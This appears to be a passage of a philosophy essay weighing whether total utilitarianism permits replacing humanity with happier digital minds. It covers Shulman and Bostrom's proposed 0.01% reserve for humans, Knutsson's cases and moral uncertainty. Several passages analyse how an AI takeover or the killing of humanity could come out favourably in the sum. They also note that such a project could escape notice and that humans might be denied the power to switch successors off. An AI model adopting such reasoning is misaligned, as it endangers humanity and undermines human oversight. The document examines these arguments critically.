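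How such a theory treats successors depends on who counts as a person. Nozick suggested that constraints protect beings who can guide their lives by an overall conception of how they want to live. A vast population of simple, blissful minds would not qualify. The theory would forbid killing humans for their sake, but they would still have the best claim to any unowned resources, because giving them these would produce the most welfare.

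Successors who could plan their lives would have the same protection as humans. That makes the theory easier to defend to them than one that reserves rights for our species. It also means that humans wouldn't be allowed to kill them to regain what humanity had lost.

### Replacement without a violated right

The table shows how each addition to the sum bears on the three forms of replacement.

| Addition to the sum | Killing | Fading out by choice | Loss of resources |
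|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people have a claim to be kept | counts against it | no objection | counts against it |
| Humanity has a claim to be kept | counts against it | counts against it | counts against it |
| Ban on killing | forbids it | no objection | no objection |
| Ban on killing and theft | forbids it | no objection | protects what people own |
| Right to the means of life | forbids it | no objection | forbids it, if there is enough for everyone |

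The peaceful replacement that Shiller proposes violates nobody's rights, and rights might even protect it. If people may decide whether to have children, nobody may compel them to continue the species. The value of humanity gives them a reason to have children, but they are free not to act on that reason.

The loss of resources is more worrying because humans might not choose it. Shulman and Bostrom note that moral theories with constraints often treat giving away one's own possessions as more than duty requires, and taking other people's as wrong. The rule against taking protects a human who owns a farm, but not one who owns nothing and lives on wages. Digital minds might multiply until wages barely covered the cost of running them. An employer who hired them at that wage would not violate anyone's rights, though a human could no longer live on that wage.

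That human could ask the state for help, but so could the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the digital minds could have the stronger claim, because the same money would do them far more good. Nozick himself denied that a right to life is a right to whatever one needs to live.

Nozick placed one limit on property that could help. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, because this would leave others worse off than if nobody owned it. Successors who bought all the world's farmland and let humans starve might violate this limit too. But the limit doesn't settle who should get the water when there isn't enough for everyone.

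A right to the means of life would go further than Nozick does, but it has the same problem as the basic income. If digital minds also have the right and keep copying themselves, no budget will be large enough to provide for them all, so the right could protect humans only if something also limited the number of copies.

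## Keeping the sum and reserving a share for humanity

Rights and claims to be kept both supplement the utilitarian sum. Some people sympathetic to utilitarianism think it needs no supplement. They argue that trying to replace humanity would hardly ever produce the most welfare, or that successors could have nearly all the resources and still leave humans enough to flourish.

### Whether killing would ever be the best option

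Critics of utilitarianism often imagine a doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. Utilitarians can reply that people would probably find out and then avoid hospitals. Knutsson considers whether a similar reply works when the plan is to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings.

There are good practical reasons against such a plan. It could go wrong and leave no welfare at all. People who accommodate one another's wishes also have a better chance of achieving what matters most to them. Knutsson mentions another reason. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do. Someone who decides to kill everyone on Earth then has evidence that similar agents elsewhere will be just as ruthless in pursuing their own values. This counts against the killing only on some theories of rational choice, because the decision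 on Earth doesn't cause the decisions elsewhere.

Knutsson still thinks somebody might one day be confident enough in an AI's values for the killing to be the best option. AI also has obvious benefits, so developing one looks less suspicious than developing a lethal virus, and other people would be less likely to stop the project in time.

The risk of failure may deter a utilitarian less than it seems. Suppose that the successors' future would contain 1,000 times as much welfare as a human one, and that a failed attempt would leave nothing. An attempt with a 1% chance of success then has ten times the expected welfare of leaving humanity alone. The main reason against such an attempt is that waiting may be better. If waiting would raise the chance of success from 1% to 80%, it would have higher expected welfare than trying now. But this is a reason to replace humanity carefully rather than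 to keep it. And if humans faded out by choice, as Shiller proposes, most of the practical objections to killing would not apply.

### Firm rules against killing

Utilitarians can also recommend that people follow firm rules instead of calculating the best action each time. People make mistakes when they calculate, especially when they have something to gain, so someone who would never consider killing a patient for her organs will probably do more good over a lifetime than someone who calculates. Philosophers call this position indirect act-utilitarianism.

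Knutsson gives three reasons why relying on good habits doesn't solve the problem. First, the theory still implies that killing everyone is right whenever it produces the most welfare, so a person whose good habits prevented it would fail to do the right thing. Second, the best habits aren't the same for everyone. It might be best for most people to be incapable of such an act, but for a president or the head of a company to be prepared for it. Third, if people should ever calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this high.

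A utilitarian could answer that people can often sense when someone is prepared to kill, and will refuse to work with that person. This answer might work better for AI than for people. If engineers could inspect an AI's dispositions, humans would trust it with power only if it would never replace them, so even a utilitarian designer would have a reason to build an AI that never would. That reason would be much weaker if nobody could inspect the AI's dispositions.

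Under rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare, so killing everyone could be wrong even if it raised the total. But total welfare still determines which rules are best. A rule against killing that made an exception for super-beneficiaries might produce more welfare than one without exceptions, particularly among AIs that could apply the exception reliably.

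### Doubt about machine welfare

Commenters on the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* defend utilitarians more simply. They argue that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs might have no welfare, or their lives might be bad. One commenter adds that an AI with arbitrary goals wouldn't maximise anybody's welfare, including its own.

The first doubt is reasonable, because some philosophers defend theories on which only biological brains can be conscious. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even Shulman and Bostrom's Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination is compatible with such theories, since it covers only beings with the same conscious experience.

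Doubt about whether successors are conscious has to be extreme to change the ranking by itself. If there is a 10% chance that they are conscious, a thousandfold advantage in welfare becomes a hundredfold advantage in expected welfare. Humans would rank higher only if the chance were below 0.1%. The possibility of misery matters more, because an even chance of bliss or equal misery has an expected welfare of zero.

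Doubt about whether successors are conscious gives utilitarians a good reason to keep some humans around. Suppose we are 90% sure that successors are conscious, and keeping humans would take 0.01% of all resources. The expected loss is about 0.009% of the welfare that a universe of conscious successors would contain. In the other 10% of cases, the universe is full of machines that feel nothing, and surviving humans might notice the mistake and replace them with beings that do feel. If the humans had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the expected gain would exceed that loss. However, they would need enough power to take resources back from the machines, and the argument would no longer apply once everybody was certain that the machines were conscious.

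A protection based on doubt might also end for political reasons. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies could persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would provide an "ethical" pretext for neglecting human needs. This is a danger if governments then distribute resources by the plain sum. But if machines can suffer, denying it would be a poor way to protect humans. A government could recognise their suffering without giving them all its resources.

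### One ten-thousandth for humanity

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that would work even if machines certainly had welfare. They compare three policies:

| Policy | Successors' share | Humans' share | Value by the utilitarian sum | Value by an ordinary human standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 100% | 0.1% of the maximum | 100% |
| B | 100% | none | 100% | 0% |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% | about 99.99% | perhaps 90% or more |

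The scores for C are theirs. The 0.1% for A is based on the assumption that successors are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and the 0% for B on the assumption that humans die out. Hong's square-root formula also gives humans 0.01% if successors are 10,000 times as efficient.

Shulman and Bostrom think it makes sense to reduce the chances of both A and B to make C more likely. Each side might be wrong about morality, and a compromise respects people's disagreement and helps avoid a fight. If utilitarians and their opponents each had an even chance of getting their way, each side could expect a score of about 50%, whereas C gives utilitarians 99.99% and their opponents 90%. Shulman and Bostrom would include safeguards against creating minds with superhumanly bad lives, since humans can thrive without such minds and almost every moral view condemns making them.

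Bostrom made a similar suggestion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Even if nearly all of the accessible universe became hedonium, we could set aside the Milky Way for ourselves, and about a hundred billion other galaxies would remain for producing pleasure. Shulman agreed in a 2019 online discussion of Knutsson's cases and wrote that refusing to leave existing beings even one galaxy would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident".

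A reserved share has an advantage over a moral weight if successors become more efficient at turning resources into welfare. With a tenfold gain, a weight that used to protect humans may no longer be large enough, but reserving 0.01% of resources for humans still reduces total welfare by about 0.01%.

It is less clear that humans would be 90% as well off. According to the forum post on Shulman and Bostrom's paper, they don't state their argument for this figure. Presumably they mean that extra wealth does little for people who already have a great deal. But the post adds that Bostrom had earlier suggested humans might find expensive new ways to live extraordinarily well, in which case the other 99.99% would be worth more to them.

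The figure also depends on an enormously rich economy. World output today is roughly $120 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that, divided among eight billion people, is about $1.50 each. The economy would have to be 10,000 times larger for a 0.01% share to provide today's average income. If it were only 100 times larger, humans would need 1% of it, and the proportional loss to the sum would be about a hundred times as great. The loss would therefore be smallest in the distant future, and humans would first have to survive the years when it is large.

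### How much protection the sum would pay for

This calculation uses Shulman and Bostrom's figures but is not theirs. Suppose a future that belongs entirely to successors contains 100 units of welfare. Reserving 0.01% of the resources for humans lowers the total by 0.01. Lowering the chance of that future by one percentage point lowers expected welfare by 1, a hundred times as much. By itself, the reserve only lowers the sum, so a utilitarian would grant it only for some further reason, such as cooperation or doubt about morality. Someone willing to give up 0.01 for humanity's sake, and no more, could accept a fall of 0.01 of a percentage point in the chance of the successors' future instead of the reserve, but not a fall of a full point.

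Someone willing to give up at most 0.01 for humanity's sake could instead accept a fall of 0.01 of a percentage point in the chance that the successors' future comes about, but would refuse a fall of a full point.

Protecting the reserve effectively might well reduce the expected sum of welfare by a full 1%. Suppose that humans keep the power to switch off the successors' computers, so that nobody can seize the reserve, and that there is a 1% chance they will use this power to end the successors' future. A utilitarian who was happy to grant humans the reserve would then have to refuse them the power to defend it.

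AI Frontiers makes a similar objection without the arithmetic. The essay compares the reserve to a terrarium and argues that the reserve still shows utilitarians' priorities. Nobody can control the development of AI precisely enough to guarantee humans their 0.01%, and utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

One commenter on the forum thread replies that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively". But according to the essay, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished threats to all intelligent life originating on Earth from threats to humans specifically. If blissful AIs outlived us, only the second kind of disaster would have happened, so people who worry about extinction may not be worried about this outcome. The same commenter points out that impartiality would also have required slave owners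 to free their slaves, a conclusion they wouldn't have liked either. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects impartiality merely because its implications are unwelcome, but it doesn't address the objection to the reserve.

Shulman gave a different reply in the 2019 discussion. He thinks utilitarians should commit in advance not to trample on other people's values, because they would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. They could do so by making their conduct transparent or by transferring power to people with less radical views. Knutsson asked about a dictator who had made no such commitment and was strong enough to ignore everyone else. Shulman granted that one could describe a case in which this dictator would commit atrocities, and took that as a reason for everyone else to keep such people out of power.

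Shulman also said that he isn't a utilitarian, and that he would reject sacrificing everyone for a tiny proportional gain even if there were no practical reasons against it. His position is sensible, but another participant pointed out that a pure utilitarian can't adopt it. Bostrom also acknowledged that if morality requires the most pleasure, preferring to keep the Milky Way for humanity means not always putting morality first.

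### How much moral uncertainty adds

Utilitarians have a further reason to protect humans, which is that utilitarianism might be wrong. Suppose someone divides their confidence between total utilitarianism and a human-centred view that scores the three policies by the human standard in the table. For each policy, they could multiply each view's score by their confidence in that view and add the results, then choose the policy with the highest total. To do this, they first have to put the two views' scores on a common scale.

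People who are unsure which view is right could treat the best outcome on each view as equally important. Or they could assume that a unit of welfare matters equally on both views. In that case, if successors are 1,000 times as efficient, the best outcome for humans is worth only a thousandth as much as the best outcome for successors. The next table shows how confident they would have to be in the human-centred view to prefer protecting humans over giving successors everything.

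| Common scale | Reserve with no added risk | Reserve that also costs successors one point of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcomes equally important | about 0.01% | about 1% |
| Units of welfare equally important | 10% | 92% |

On the first scale, even a strongly committed utilitarian should make sacrifices for protection that works, whereas on the second only someone who rejects utilitarianism almost completely should do so. If successors were a million times as efficient, even the reserve with no added risk would require 99% confidence in the human-centred view.

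Shulman and Bostrom recognise that different ways of handling uncertainty lead to different policies. Some recommend spending everything on super-beneficiaries even if this is probably not the best use of resources. Others recommend setting something aside for existing humans even if spending everything on super-beneficiaries is probably best, which they find more plausible. Most people would agree with them, but there is no accepted method for choosing the scale. Someone who picks a scale because it protects humans is relying on a preference that isn't part of the sum.

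### Keeping the bargain

Even if everybody agrees to policy C in advance, successors could gain another 0.01% later by taking the reserve. If humans had nothing left to offer, the expected benefits of cooperation would no longer restrain them. A share based on bargaining power would shrink as humans lost that power, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that such approaches come close to "might makes right".

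They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will design their own successors to want the same. Voting rules could also help. If people could make exact copies of themselves, we would probably require each person to share a single vote with their copies, and we could apply the same rule to digital minds.

The same forum post defends the fairness of giving a human far more than a digital mind by comparing it to disability benefits. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, because their needs are greater, and few people call this discrimination. In the earlier basic income example, paying 100 humans 1,000 each and 900 digital minds 10 each would cost 109,000 a month, slightly more than the 100,000 available. But the cost would keep growing as the minds copied themselves, so this solution also requires a limit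 on copying.

Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans to protecting the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family, all of which people support at some expense. They take more seriously the worry that engineering minds to consent to the arrangement would be wrong. Many people would object if parents genetically engineered their children to be obedient. However, parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have hidden desires that conflicted with the desire to obey, and careful design might prevent such a conflict in a digital mind.

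This seems the most promising way to make the reserve last. But a mind that keeps the reserve because it wants humans to flourish, even when taking it would produce more welfare, isn't a total utilitarian, so the designers would have to give their successors a different formula from their own.

### Declining to make super-beneficiaries

Humans could avoid the problem by never making super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom describe an argument for this from the bioethicist Nicholas Agar's 2010 book *Humanity's End*. The argument is that we have a reason not to create beings with much stronger claims to resources than ours, because once they existed, we might have to give them everything.

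A total utilitarian can't accept that reason, because the transfer would increase total welfare. In Hong's example, never making the successors gives up 99.9% of the possible welfare, nearly 10,000 times as much as the reserve gives up. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone who places great value on creating good lives would regard never making them as an existential catastrophe, even if every human lived happily.

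Some people who see no need to create happy beings for their own sake might still have to make super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom mention views on which we must keep the total welfare of the future above zero. If the future were going to contain a million units of unavoidable misery, 1,000 successors with a welfare of 1,000 each would be just enough to offset it.

The sum is much more favourable to delay. In a future lasting a billion years, a pause of 1,000 years loses roughly 0.0001% of the welfare, provided the resources are still there afterwards. The pause would be worthwhile if it made the successors even slightly less likely to be miserable or unconscious. Many generations of humans could live in the meantime, but once further research stopped improving the odds, making the successors would produce the larger sum.

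Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, proposes controlling which machine minds we create and admit to our society. Agar's book had criticised Hughes, a long-standing defender of human enhancement. Hughes still thinks gradually enhanced humans are no threat, because they remain somebody's daughter or neighbour, but he now thinks Agar's warning applies to superintelligent machines. He wants democratic states to decide whether to let machines with wills of their own emerge, and to expand their legal status only as they earn trust. He thinks we can admit new beings to the moral community without letting them subjugate those who already belong to it.

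This is a reasonable policy for people who value that community for its own sake. A utilitarian could support it to avoid dangerous mistakes, but not as a permanent barrier to machines that had proved trustworthy and extremely happy. The policy would also have to work everywhere, because if one laboratory secretly made a billion super-beneficiaries, their welfare would still count in the sum even if a state refused them citizenship.
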